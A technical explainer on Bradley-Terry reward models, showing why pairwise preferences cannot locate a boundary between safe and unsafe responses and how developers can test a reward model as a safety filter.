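# Bradley-Terry preference models and the boundary between safe and unsafe responses

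## Pairwise comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model for judgements of the form "this one is better than that one". It gives every item a score, and the probability that one item beats another depends on the difference between their scores. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists applications including chess, wine tasting, journal citations and university rankings. Developers of language models also usually base their reward models on it. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt (what the user typed) and a response (the text the language model produced for it) and returns a single score, which is higher for responses that people tend to prefer.

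Developers often want to use this score for more than ranking responses. Some responses, such as a confident answer that gives a dangerous dose of a drug, are unacceptable and not merely worse than others. To keep unacceptable responses from users, developers need a boundary on the score scale between acceptable (safe) and unacceptable (unsafe) responses. They often already have comparison data, so they naturally look for the boundary there. Whether they can find it depends on how comparisons are converted into scores.

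### Why annotators compare

Asking annotators which of two responses is better avoids much of the inconsistency that comes from asking them to score each response out of ten. One annotator's six is another's eight, and the same annotator may score more strictly in the afternoon than in the morning. A strict annotator and a generous one can disagree about every score and still agree on which of two responses is better.

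Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured the error rates of scoring and direct comparison in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each experiment had 100 participants, randomly assigned either to give numbers or to choose which of two items had the larger number. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, then counted the errors in both versions. For distances between cities, direct comparisons were wrong 17% of the time, against 46% for comparisons derived from numbers. For ages judged from photographs, the figures were 13% and 17%. For advertising taglines, where no true answer exists and "error" means disagreement among participants, they were 29% and 31%. Direct comparison had a lower error rate and took less time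 in all seven tasks, though some of the differences in error were small.

The advantage of comparisons over ratings is a little surprising, because ratings seem to contain strictly more information. They can be sorted into an order, but they can't be recovered from that order alone. Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare two things by rating each and then subtracting, so rating adds noise that a direct comparison avoids. However, a comparison yields one bit and a rating on a 100-point scale can yield far more, so they advise using comparisons only when the noise is low enough to make up for the difference. They recommend first trying both methods on a few items with known answers.

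In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality for each of 30 tasks, and asked 51 practising lawyers to judge them. Each lawyer scored documents against an expert-written rubric for some tasks and picked the better document of each pair for others. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the comparisons into a ranking, which had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.150 for the rubric scores. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, and the median rubric score took 4.73 minutes.

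Those two correlations make the gap look larger than it is for any one judgement. A single comparison favoured the intended better document 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for rubric scores. The better documents were also longer. When Yang and colleagues collected 300 further comparisons with the lengths reversed, they estimated that about 66% of the original above-chance preference for the better document was associated with length. They do not call all of this bias, because careful legal work may need more words. Still, preferences can reflect length as well as quality, and a reward model trained on such preferences will learn both.

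Language-model developers mostly follow the same practice. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), annotators typically see two responses to one prompt and mark a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Training often uses only the direction of the preference, not its strength. Lambert also points out that the chosen response need not be correct, because annotators only judge it better than the alternative. For example, if both responses recommend a harmful dose, one is still labeled as preferred.

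### The model and where it came from

Suppose each item i has a positive strength p_i. The Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that a judge prefers i to j at

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

An item with three times the strength of its rival therefore wins three comparisons out of four. A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so it is convenient to write each strength as p_i = e^(r_i), where the score r_i may be any real number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i) gives the form that the machine-learning literature uses:

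P(i over j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

σ is the logistic function, also called the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.5, a large positive gap gives a value close to 1, and a large negative gap gives one close to 0.

Scores are easier to interpret through odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that i beats j are p_i / p_j, and the natural logarithm of these odds, called the log-odds, is r_i − r_j. A score gap of 1 means odds of e to 1, or about 2.72 to 1, anywhere on the scale. Only score gaps affect the predictions, so adding the same constant to every score changes none of them.

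Odds therefore multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the statistician I. J. Good showed in 1955 that this requirement is enough to derive the whole model. The assumption is strong, and it is useful because it lets the model predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists intransitive human preferences among the model's limitations, along with its inability to record ties. Another limitation it lists matters more for safety, because a single score has to represent every dimension of quality. A response can be safe but useless, or helpful but risky. The score has to trade these qualities off, so two responses can have the same score for quite different reasons.

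According to Hamilton and colleagues, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo documented the Bradley-Terry model in 1928 in work on chess. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had published a closely related account of comparative judgement in 1927. Its later standard form uses the normal distribution where Bradley-Terry uses the logistic function, but the two usually give very similar fits. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived it from his Choice Axiom, which implies that the relative odds of choosing between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer, so some authors call it the "Bradley-Terry-Luce" model. The Elo ratings that chess players use today are based on a closely related model.

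### From comparisons to a reward model

Zermelo estimated a separate strength for each chess player from their results. This won't work for language model responses, because models keep producing new ones, so a developer needs a function that can score a response no annotator has seen. The standard method is to take an existing language model and add a small layer that converts its final internal state into one number, written r(x, y) for prompt x and response y.

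Each training example is a triple of a prompt x, the response y_w that the annotator preferred (w for "winner"), and the response y_l that the annotator rejected (l for "loser"). Training minimizes a loss function derived from maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable.

For one comparison, the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's actual choice is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). If the comparisons are independent given the scores, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving the maximum, and a minus sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Each comparison then contributes

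loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes this as the default objective for training reward models on pairwise data.

If the model gives both responses the same score, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 if the preferred response scores 1 higher and to 0.05 if it scores 3 higher, but rises to 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap has size 1 − σ(gap), so training makes large corrections where the model has the order wrong and very small ones where the preferred response is already far ahead.

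With a single comparison from a single annotator, minimising the loss would drive the winner's score up forever. When annotators disagree, the loss is lowest at a finite gap between the two scores. If 73 out of 100 annotators prefer one response to another, the average loss is lowest when the gap is the log-odds of 0.73, which is very nearly 1. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) expresses this generally using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Minimising the loss is the same as minimising the divergence between the annotators' votes and the model's predicted votes. A well-fitted gap therefore estimates how people would divide between two responses.

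### What developers do with the score

The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to obtain high scores from a reward model. In Lambert's description, developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the reward model scores the language model's responses, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. In this setting the language model is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Developers usually add a penalty, again a KL divergence, for moving too far from the starting model. The score is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy optimised strongly enough will find responses that score well but that nobody would like.

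Best-of-N sampling does not train the policy further. The system draws N responses to the user's prompt, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. This takes more computation per answer. The method uses only the order of the scores within one prompt, and it always returns a response, even if all N are bad.

Rejection sampling is a form of filtering in which developers generate many responses, keep those with high scores and train the policy on them. Lambert describes two ways to choose the responses. Developers can take the best response to each prompt, or they can pool the responses to all prompts and take the highest scores overall. In his example, which has five prompts and four responses to each, selecting the top five overall picks two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, because the third prompt's second-best response scores 0.7 and the fifth prompt's best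 scores only 0.6. Pooling therefore relies on the assumption that a response scoring 0.6 on one prompt is worse than a response scoring 0.7 on another, while taking the best response to each prompt does not.

A developer can also filter at the moment of use by withholding any response that scores below a cut-off. This requires even more of the score, because the system may have only one response and must accept or reject it by its score alone, without comparing it to another.

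### Four responses to a dosing question

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller to give a small child. The language model produces four responses, A, B, C and D, and a reward model trained on comparisons scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1. A response with score r has strength p = e^r.

| Response | Score r | Strength p | Probability that A beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | – |
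| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.73 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| D | −1 | 0.37 | 0.95 |

Both forms of the model give the same probabilities. The probability that A beats B is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73 using the strengths and σ(2 − 1) = σ(1) = 0.73 using the scores. A's score is 2 higher than C's and 3 higher than D's, so A beats C with probability σ(2) = 0.88 and D with probability σ(3) = 0.95. The odds multiply, so if A beats B at 2.72 to 1 and B beats C at 2.72 to 1, then A beats C at 2.72² ≈ 7.39 to 1.

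For some purposes, a developer needs only this. Best-of-4 returns A. If the system had drawn only B, C and D, it would have returned B. RLHF would make A more probable relative to D. None of these steps requires knowing whether a response recommends a dose that is safe for the child.

Now suppose the developer wants to block unsafe responses before they reach the parent. The annotators have only compared responses, and nobody has given any response a safety label, which is a judgement of whether a single response is safe or unsafe on its own. The language model then produces only response B. The Bradley-Terry model gives B a score of 1 and predicts that annotators would prefer it to C 73% of the time and to D 88% of the time, but would usually prefer A to it. The developer has to decide whether to block B.

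## Why comparisons alone do not fix a boundary

The developer cannot tell from the data whether to block response B. The comparisons show how far B scores above C and below A, but the boundary could lie above A, below D or anywhere between them. More comparisons of the same kind would give more precise distances but would not locate the boundary.

### Shifting every score

Take a reward model r(x, y) and pick any number b(x) for each prompt x. Add that number, called an offset, to the score of every response to the prompt:

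r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + b(x).

For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, the new gap is

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = [r(x, y₁) + b(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + b(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The Bradley-Terry model predicts preferences from this gap alone, so r and r′ make the same prediction for every pair. Zhao (2026) gives this proof in *From Approximation to Emergence* and concludes that the zero level of a reward model is "arbitrary for each prompt". The same freedom appears in the older notation, which uses strengths instead of scores. Hamilton and colleagues show that these strengths are unique only up to a multiplicative constant. Adding b to both scores multiplies both strengths by e^b, which cancels in p_i / (p_i + p_j).

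Collecting more comparisons does not determine the offset, because r and r′ give the same probability to every choice an annotator makes and therefore fit a dataset of any size equally well. Statisticians call a quantity "identified" if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Comparisons can identify the gaps in score between responses to one prompt, but not the offset.

Applying the logistic function to a single score does not give the probability that a response is safe. For B, σ(1) = 0.73 is the probability that B is preferred to a response whose score is zero, which in this example is C. If the developer adds 3 to all four scores, B's figure rises to σ(4) = 0.98, but B is no safer than before. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes the general point that a single reward score has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning.

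### Two worlds with the same comparisons

Suppose every response has a true level of acceptability, positive if it is safe and negative if it is unsafe, and that annotators choose between responses exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts from those levels. Both of the following cases fit the dosing data.

| Response | Reward model's score | Acceptability in the mixed world | Acceptability in the dangerous world |
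|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 (safe) | −0.5 (unsafe) |
| B | 1 | 0.5 (safe) | −1.5 (unsafe) |
| C | 0 | −0.5 (unsafe) | −2.5 (unsafe) |
| D | −1 | −1.5 (unsafe) | −3.5 (unsafe) |

In the mixed world, A and B recommend a dose that suits a small child, and C and D recommend too much. In the dangerous world, all four recommend too much, and annotators prefer the smaller overdoses. A's score is 1 higher than B's in both worlds, so 73% of annotators prefer A to B in both. Every other pair also has the same preference rate in both worlds.

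A cut-off of 0.5 on the reward model's scale makes no mistakes in the mixed world, but it lets through two answers that recommend overdoses in the dangerous world. A cut-off above 2 makes no mistakes in the dangerous world, but it withholds two good answers in the mixed one. To choose between them, the developer has to know which world the parent lives in, and can't learn this from the comparisons because they are the same in both.

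Real annotators might behave differently when every answer is dangerous. For example, they might stop caring which answer wins, and their votes would drift towards 50–50. The Bradley-Terry model does not include this effect, and the drift would be hard to use as a sign of danger because votes also come out near 50–50 when all the answers are good and similar in quality.

### Scores on different prompts

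The offset b(x) can take a different value for each prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. Suppose the parent also asks how to get crayon off a wall, and the reward model gives one of the answers a score of 1, the same as B. The developer can add 2 to every dosing score and subtract 3 from every crayon score without changing any predicted comparison. The two scores therefore can't be compared with each other, and B may recommend an overdose even though the crayon answer with the same score is harmless advice about baking soda.

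This also undermines pooling. In Lambert's example, the developer who pooled all the responses selected none for the fifth prompt. If every comparison were between responses to the same prompt, the developer could add 0.2 to all of the fifth prompt's scores without changing how well the scores fit the comparisons. That prompt's best response would then score 0.8 instead of 0.6 and be selected.

The same network scores all the prompts, but its shared parameters only loosely constrain how the offsets for different prompts relate. Because the network takes the prompt as input, it can compute a number from the prompt alone and add it to every response's score without changing the comparison loss. A more rigid model, such as a weighted sum of a few features of the response, could rule out most of these offsets. But that restriction would come from the designer's assumption, which no within-prompt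 comparison would have tested.

### Where the zero comes from in practice

A trained reward model still outputs definite numbers, so its scale has a zero point even though comparisons don't fix it. Part of the zero point's position comes from initialisation. The last layer often adds a constant to every score, and this constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the comparison loss never moves it from its starting value. The rest of the offset shifts as a side effect of learning the differences between scores.

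Other developers choose the zero deliberately. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, use comparisons to rank items such as student essays. They require the scores to sum to zero because the model depends only on differences between scores. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a similar step for ranking software-engineering agents' attempts. It re-centres the scores after each round of fitting because only their relative values matter later. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends subtracting a running mean from the rewards.

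Regularisation, which penalises large scores, has much the same effect. If the gaps between scores are fixed and an offset b is added to every score, the penalty Σ(r_i + b)² is smallest when the shifted scores average zero. The penalty therefore puts zero at the average score, though it also shrinks the gaps somewhat.

The four dosing scores have an average of 0.5. Centring turns them into 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, which puts zero between B and C. That happens to be the boundary in the mixed world. But if the developer leaves D out, the average becomes 1 and B's centred score becomes 0. If the developer leaves out C as well, B's score falls to −0.5, even though its text hasn't changed. A centred zero marks the average of the responses the developer included, just as a centred zero for essays marks the average essay in the batch, which may or may not deserve to pass.

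### When helpfulness outweighs safety

Even if the developer could fix the zero and align the offsets of all the prompts, an unsafe response could still score higher than a safe one, because each score combines safety with other qualities that can outweigh it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the ideal score as a weighted sum of these qualities and notes that a preference label doesn't record which of them decided the comparison.

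Suppose a response's score is its helpfulness, minus a penalty of 4 if it is unsafe. A cautious answer that only tells a parent to ring a pharmacist has a helpfulness of 1 and no penalty, so it scores 1. A fluent, detailed answer that recommends an overdose has a helpfulness of 6, so it scores 2 after the penalty. Any cut-off low enough to accept the cautious answer therefore also accepts the one recommending an overdose.

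Annotators' habits can have the same effect. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers systematic preferences for familiar formats or concise answers that annotators apply by default rather than through deliberate judgement. Bradley-Terry scores can represent such a habit perfectly, so the fitted reward includes it, and the ranking of a pair reverses whenever the habit outweighs the deliberate judgement. Better fitting won't remove the problem, because the scores already predict annotators' choices correctly.

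This problem is separate from the arbitrary zero and the arbitrary offsets, and solving one does not solve the others. Comparisons between prompts can align the offsets but leave the zero arbitrary. Safety labels can show that no cut-off works, but they don't change how the score orders the responses. A score can rank the responses to each prompt perfectly by safety while its zero and offsets remain arbitrary.

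A single score can rank all safe responses above all unsafe ones. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 6 and the penalty for an unsafe response is 10, safe responses score between 0 and 6 and unsafe ones between −10 and −4. Anyone who knows the formula can put the boundary between −4 and 0.

The developer has only the fitted scores, not the formula. Suppose six responses to one prompt score 7, 6.5, 2, 1.5, −3 and −3.5. The scores have two gaps of 4.5, one below the second response and one below the fourth. Either gap could separate safe responses from unsafe ones, and the other could separate fluent responses from clumsy ones. All six could also be safe, or all six unsafe.

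The developer also cannot rely on the widest gap in scores to locate the boundary. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the model has finite estimates only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. This condition fails if annotators always prefer safe responses to unsafe ones. The likelihood then keeps rising as the two groups' scores move apart, so the width of the gap depends on how long training ran and how strongly the developer penalised large scores. Unanimous preferences about anything else, such as spelling, would produce the same kind of gap.

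### Training a policy without a zero

An obvious objection is that RLHF works without anyone having located a zero. The objection is correct about training, and the mathematics shows why. For a prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The first sum is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is the KL divergence from the starting model, written π_ref and called the reference policy, and the positive number β sets the size of the penalty. The probabilities π(y|x) have to sum to 1, and a Lagrange multiplier λ enforces this. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives

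r(x, y) − β(log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + 1) + λ = 0.

β and λ are the same for every response, so log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] equals r(x, y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials and making the probabilities sum to 1 gives the optimum that Zhao derives:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y′ π_ref(y′|x) exp(r(x, y′)/β).

Adding b(x) to every score multiplies the numerator and every term of Z(x) by exp(b(x)/β). These factors cancel, so the optimal policy stays the same.

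If the reference policy produces each of the four dosing responses 25% of the time and β is 1, the optimal policy produces A 64% of the time, B 24%, C 9% and D 3%. In the mixed world, training raises the share of safe answers from 50% to 88%. In the dangerous world, every answer is an overdose both before and after training. Lowering β to 0.5 raises A's share to 86%, but A is still an overdose in the dangerous world.

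A real policy can produce many more responses than the four in this example. If annotators prefer the safe ones, RLHF will make those more probable even if no one knows where the boundary is. So a ranking can be enough to make a policy safer, but not to determine whether it has become safe enough.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and it makes use of the same cancellation. Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives

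r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of every comparison. The remaining term is a score with a definite zero, which marks a response that is as probable after training as before. In the dosing example, B's share falls from 25% to 24%, so B scores about −0.05 and only A has a positive score. The sign shows whether training made a response more or less probable, which has no direct connection with whether the dose is safe.

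Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that scores can be transformed in any way that preserves their order and still work for picking good responses, as in best-of-N sampling. Other decisions need more than the order of the scores.

| Decision | What it requires from the scores |
|---|---|
| Return the best of N responses to a prompt | The order within the prompt |
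| Train a policy with a KL penalty | The gaps within the prompt |
| Pool responses to different prompts | Offsets that agree across prompts |
| Accept or reject a single response | The boundary |
| Abstain when all N responses are bad | The boundary |
| Keep a policy's average safety above a limit | A zero with a known meaning |

A filter compares a score with a fixed cut-off, as does a best-of-N system that returns a refusal when the highest score is too low, so an offset can change the outcome of both. With a cut-off of 0.5, B passes with its original score of 1 but fails if the developer first subtracts 1 from all four scores.

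A constraint on training has the same problem. Suppose the developer requires the policy's average score to be at least zero. The optimal policy for β = 1 has an average score of 1.49, which satisfies the requirement. Subtracting 2 from every score doesn't change this policy or the answers the parent receives, but it lowers the average to −0.51, which violates the requirement.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

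The offsets vary because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so a natural remedy is to compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues argue for this, though their main aim is more accurate rankings.

Sun and colleagues note that reward-modelling data is sparse. Each response typically appears in one comparison, so N responses come with only N/2 comparisons. If every response had its own separate score, a constant could be added to both scores in any pair without changing the predicted preference. A network avoids this by predicting scores from features that responses share. Sun and colleagues prove that, if the true reward is smooth enough and the network meets certain conditions, the fitted score differences approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate. They summarise this as convergence to the real reward "up to an additive constant". If every comparison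 is between responses to the same prompt, that constant can differ from one prompt to the next, as the invariance proof showed.

Sun and colleagues' error bound for reward gaps contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is close to the probability that one response beats the other. This factor grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, so they advise comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. Safety data often pairs a good answer with a flagrantly bad one. Such pairs show which answer is better but give a poor estimate of how far apart the rewards are.

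The model predicts that response y₁ to prompt x₁ is preferred to response y₂ to prompt x₂ with probability σ(r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)). Adding an offset b(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x changes the gap by b(x₁) − b(x₂), so the prediction stays the same only if the two offsets are equal. If a chain of such comparisons links all the prompts, every offset must equal the same constant c, so a dataset with 10,000 prompts has one free offset instead of 10,000.

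Sun and colleagues also expect annotators to make fewer mistakes when comparing responses to different prompts. They assume that annotators judge more accurately when the true scores are further apart, and responses to different prompts differ more on average than responses one model gives to the same prompt. In an example with normally distributed scores, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly, and doubling the spread of the scores raises this to 77.8%.

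To test the idea, Sun and colleagues trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons of responses from each of six language models, using one dataset about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. They then used each reward model to select the best of 500 responses. The selected responses were better when the reward model had been trained on comparisons of responses to different prompts rather than to the same prompt. This advantage was largest when the two responses to a prompt were similar in quality, and it shrank when the researchers paired the best of ten responses with the worst.

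The annotators in these experiments were other reward models, which can score any response to any prompt, whereas a person may have no stable view on whether a dosing answer is better than a poem. If the annotating reward model had itself learned only from comparisons within prompts, its comparisons between prompts would also include its own arbitrary offsets. Choosing the best of 500 responses tests the ranking within one prompt. The results are therefore evidence of better rankings, but they don't show that a given score indicates the same level of safety for every prompt.

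Even ideal comparisons between prompts leave the constant c undetermined, because adding c to every score on every prompt changes no prediction. The developer therefore still cannot tell the mixed world from the dangerous world, now across all prompts. Such comparisons still help considerably, because they leave only one unknown number to find. Finding it requires another kind of judgement. Annotators can give safety labels, each of which acts like a comparison with an imaginary response exactly on the boundary, or they can be given an outside option that lets them reject every response they see. The developer can also use labelled responses to calibrate the finished scores.

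### When annotators do not follow the model

So far the annotators have behaved as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives an exact test of whether any scores can reproduce a set of preferences. The test adds up the log-odds of the comparisons around each loop, and such scores exist only if every loop sums to zero. In the dosing example, the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and −2 for C over A, so the sum is zero.

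Now suppose that 73% of annotators prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C and 73% prefer C to A. The log-odds of these three preferences sum to about 3, but Bradley-Terry scores would require a sum of 0, so no scores fit. A developer can still train a reward model on these comparisons. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that training finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the annotators' preferences in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

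How often each pair is compared can decide the ranking, even when the annotators' preferences stay the same. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for every comparison. If nobody compares A with C, the best fit places A 1 above B and B 1 above C, so it predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, when the true figure is 27%. The offset remains free in both cases, because even a badly fitting Bradley-Terry model depends only on the gaps between scores.

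Pukdee and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 16 items, in which they knew the true preferences and could make them violate the Bradley-Terry model. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were wrong by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the preferences followed the model and 6.6 points when they didn't. The fitted scores approached the same target in both settings. More data brought the scores closer to the best available approximation but could not remove that approximation's error.

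Pukdee and colleagues also show that the model holds if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently from two separate distributions. The score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among preferred responses to its probability among rejected ones. This score is zero for a response equally common in both groups, but the location of that zero depends on how the developer collected the pairs. They warn that the condition can fail badly when someone produces the preferred response by editing the rejected one. A dataset that pairs dangerous answers with corrected versions of them would be an example.

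The choice of comparisons also matters on real data. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instruction-following. The models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasise safety, predicted 74.0% and 74.8% of the test preferences correctly. The model trained on SHP reached 78.4%, and the one trained on UltraFeedback itself reached 82.2%. The researchers attribute the safety datasets' weaker results to poor coverage of the differences that matter in the test data. They did not test whether models trained on general preferences can predict safety comparisons, which is what matters to a developer who hopes to build a safety filter from general preference data.

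## How to test whether a trained preference model has a usable boundary

A developer can test whether a trained reward model's scores would work as a safety filter by comparing them with safety labels. The boundary is usable if a single cut-off, chosen on one set of prompts, also separates safe from unsafe responses on other prompts. A few thousand labels are enough for a useful answer, and the reward model doesn't need retraining.

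### Step 1: Collect safety labels on many prompts

The developer samples prompts that the filter will receive, generates several responses to each with the language model, and asks annotators to label every response as safe or unsafe. Annotators should see one response at a time and work from a written rule. For the dosing question, the rule might be that a response is unsafe if it gives more than the maximum dose for the child's weight. Without a rule, annotators will apply different standards, and their disagreements will look like errors in the reward model.

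The sample needs many prompts because each prompt can have its own offset, and 2,000 responses to ten prompts would reveal only ten offsets. It also needs several responses to each prompt, because the developer can check whether safe responses score higher than unsafe ones only on prompts that have both. If 90% of responses are safe and the labels are independent, a prompt with four responses has both kinds 34% of the time, and a prompt with eight has both kinds 57% of the time. With 200 prompts and eight responses to each, annotators would label 1,600 responses, and the developer could make this check on about 114 prompts.

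Unsafe responses usually cluster on a few prompts, which lowers that number. The developer may have to add prompts that often lead to unsafe responses, but should leave them out when estimating how often the filter makes mistakes in ordinary use.

### Step 2: Plot the scores by prompt and all together

The developer can plot each response by its score, with one row per prompt and different colours for safe and unsafe responses. If the model scores safe responses above unsafe ones, the safe responses in each row lie to the right. The developer then checks whether the colours change at about the same score in every row.

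A pooled plot puts the responses to all prompts on one line. Separate clusters of safe and unsafe responses would suggest that one cut-off could work. Overlapping clusters have at least two possible causes, and plotting each prompt on its own row helps to distinguish them. If safe and unsafe responses are mixed within each row, the score is tracking something other than safety, such as fluency. If each row splits cleanly but at a different score, the offsets differ between prompts. The rows can also reveal a problem confined to one topic, such as drug doses, that an overall average would hide.

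### Step 3: Compare ranking within prompts with one pooled cut-off

The developer next measures both patterns. Within-prompt ranking accuracy is the share of safe–unsafe response pairs from the same prompt in which the safe response scores higher. Pooled accuracy is the share of all responses that a single cut-off classifies correctly. The scores in this table are invented.

| Prompt | Scores of safe responses | Scores of unsafe responses | Pairs in the right order | Correct decisions with a cut-off of 0.5 |
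|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing crayon from a wall | 6, 5 | 4, 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Painkiller dose for a child | 2, 1 | 0, −1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Heating a tent | −2, −3 | −4, −5 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| All prompts | | | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

The model ranks the responses to each prompt perfectly, but the shared cut-off lets through two unsafe cleaning tips and withholds two safe answers about the tent. No other single cut-off gets more than 8 of the 12 decisions right, and a filter that withheld everything would get 6 right. Separate cut-offs of 4.5, 0.5 and −3.5 for the three prompts would make no mistakes, so the errors come from the prompts' different score offsets.

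Comparing ranking accuracy with cut-off accuracy can mislead, because cut-off accuracy also depends on how common unsafe responses are. If 90% of responses are safe, a filter that accepts everything is 90% accurate. A fairer test compares ranking accuracy on safe–unsafe pairs from the same prompt with ranking accuracy on safe–unsafe pairs from different prompts. In the table, the safe response scores higher in all 12 same-prompt pairs but in only 12 of the 24 different-prompt pairs, which is no better than chance.

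The developer should choose the pooled cut-off on half of the prompts and measure its accuracy on the other half. Splitting the responses at random would put responses to the same prompt in both halves, so the developer would test the cut-off on prompts whose offsets had already influenced it.

If both figures are good, the reward model has a usable boundary for prompts of this kind. The offsets may have matched by chance, though, so the developer has to repeat the test after retraining. If the ranking within prompts is poor, aligning the offsets won't help, and the developer needs training data in which safety decides more of the comparisons.

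The pooled figure can also be good while the within-prompt figure is poor. This happens when the reward model gives low scores to all responses on risky subjects, where most of the unsafe responses are. The filter would then mostly detect risky prompts and withhold the correct dose along with the overdose.

*Poolwise* (2026), a benchmark for selecting responses across prompts, includes a check on the offsets that needs no safety labels. It measures how closely the score of a generic reply follows the average score of the real responses from prompt to prompt. A strong correlation suggests that the prompt accounts for much of the score, but this is inconclusive because some prompts may get better answers than others.

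### What reward-model benchmarks measure

A high score on a public benchmark can't replace this comparison, because the common benchmarks test how a model ranks responses to the same prompt. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), RewardBench checks whether the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one, and PPE Correctness provides 32 responses per prompt for pairwise and best-of-N tests. Even a test described as "pointwise" may compare responses. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), the reward model scores each mathematical proof separately, but it passes if the correct proof scores higher than the incorrect one.

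*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the ranking task harder. In most of the benchmark, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The best of the leading models it reports scored 96.9% on the 450 safety prompts. Adding a different offset to each prompt's scores would leave that figure unchanged. The benchmark also doesn't test what happens when all the responses are bad, because every set contains a correct one.

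A smaller set of 102 prompts, called Ties, comes closer to testing a boundary. Each prompt has several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, with a gap between the two groups that is wider than the spread among the correct answers. A good result shows a clear split within each prompt, but the split could fall at a different score on another prompt. A developer could test whether one boundary holds across prompts by pooling the 1,800 responses to RewardBench 2's safety prompts and looking for a single cut-off that separates the correct responses from the incorrect ones.

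*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) reports both an absolute test, which measures how well a model classifies responses as safe or unsafe, and a relative test, which measures how well it orders violations by severity. When the researchers removed parts of the training method, they found that the gains in ordering came mainly from training data about severity, while the gains in classification did not. A change in training can therefore improve one ability and do little for the other, so a developer who needs a filter should look at the classification results.

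### When clinicians prefer a response that is no safer

Poor ranking within prompts may come from the preferences themselves. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) studied how closely clinicians' preferences follow their own safety ratings. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons between 13 language models' responses to clinical questions, without knowing which model wrote each response. They also rated responses from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, with −1 or below meaning a clinically meaningful failure.

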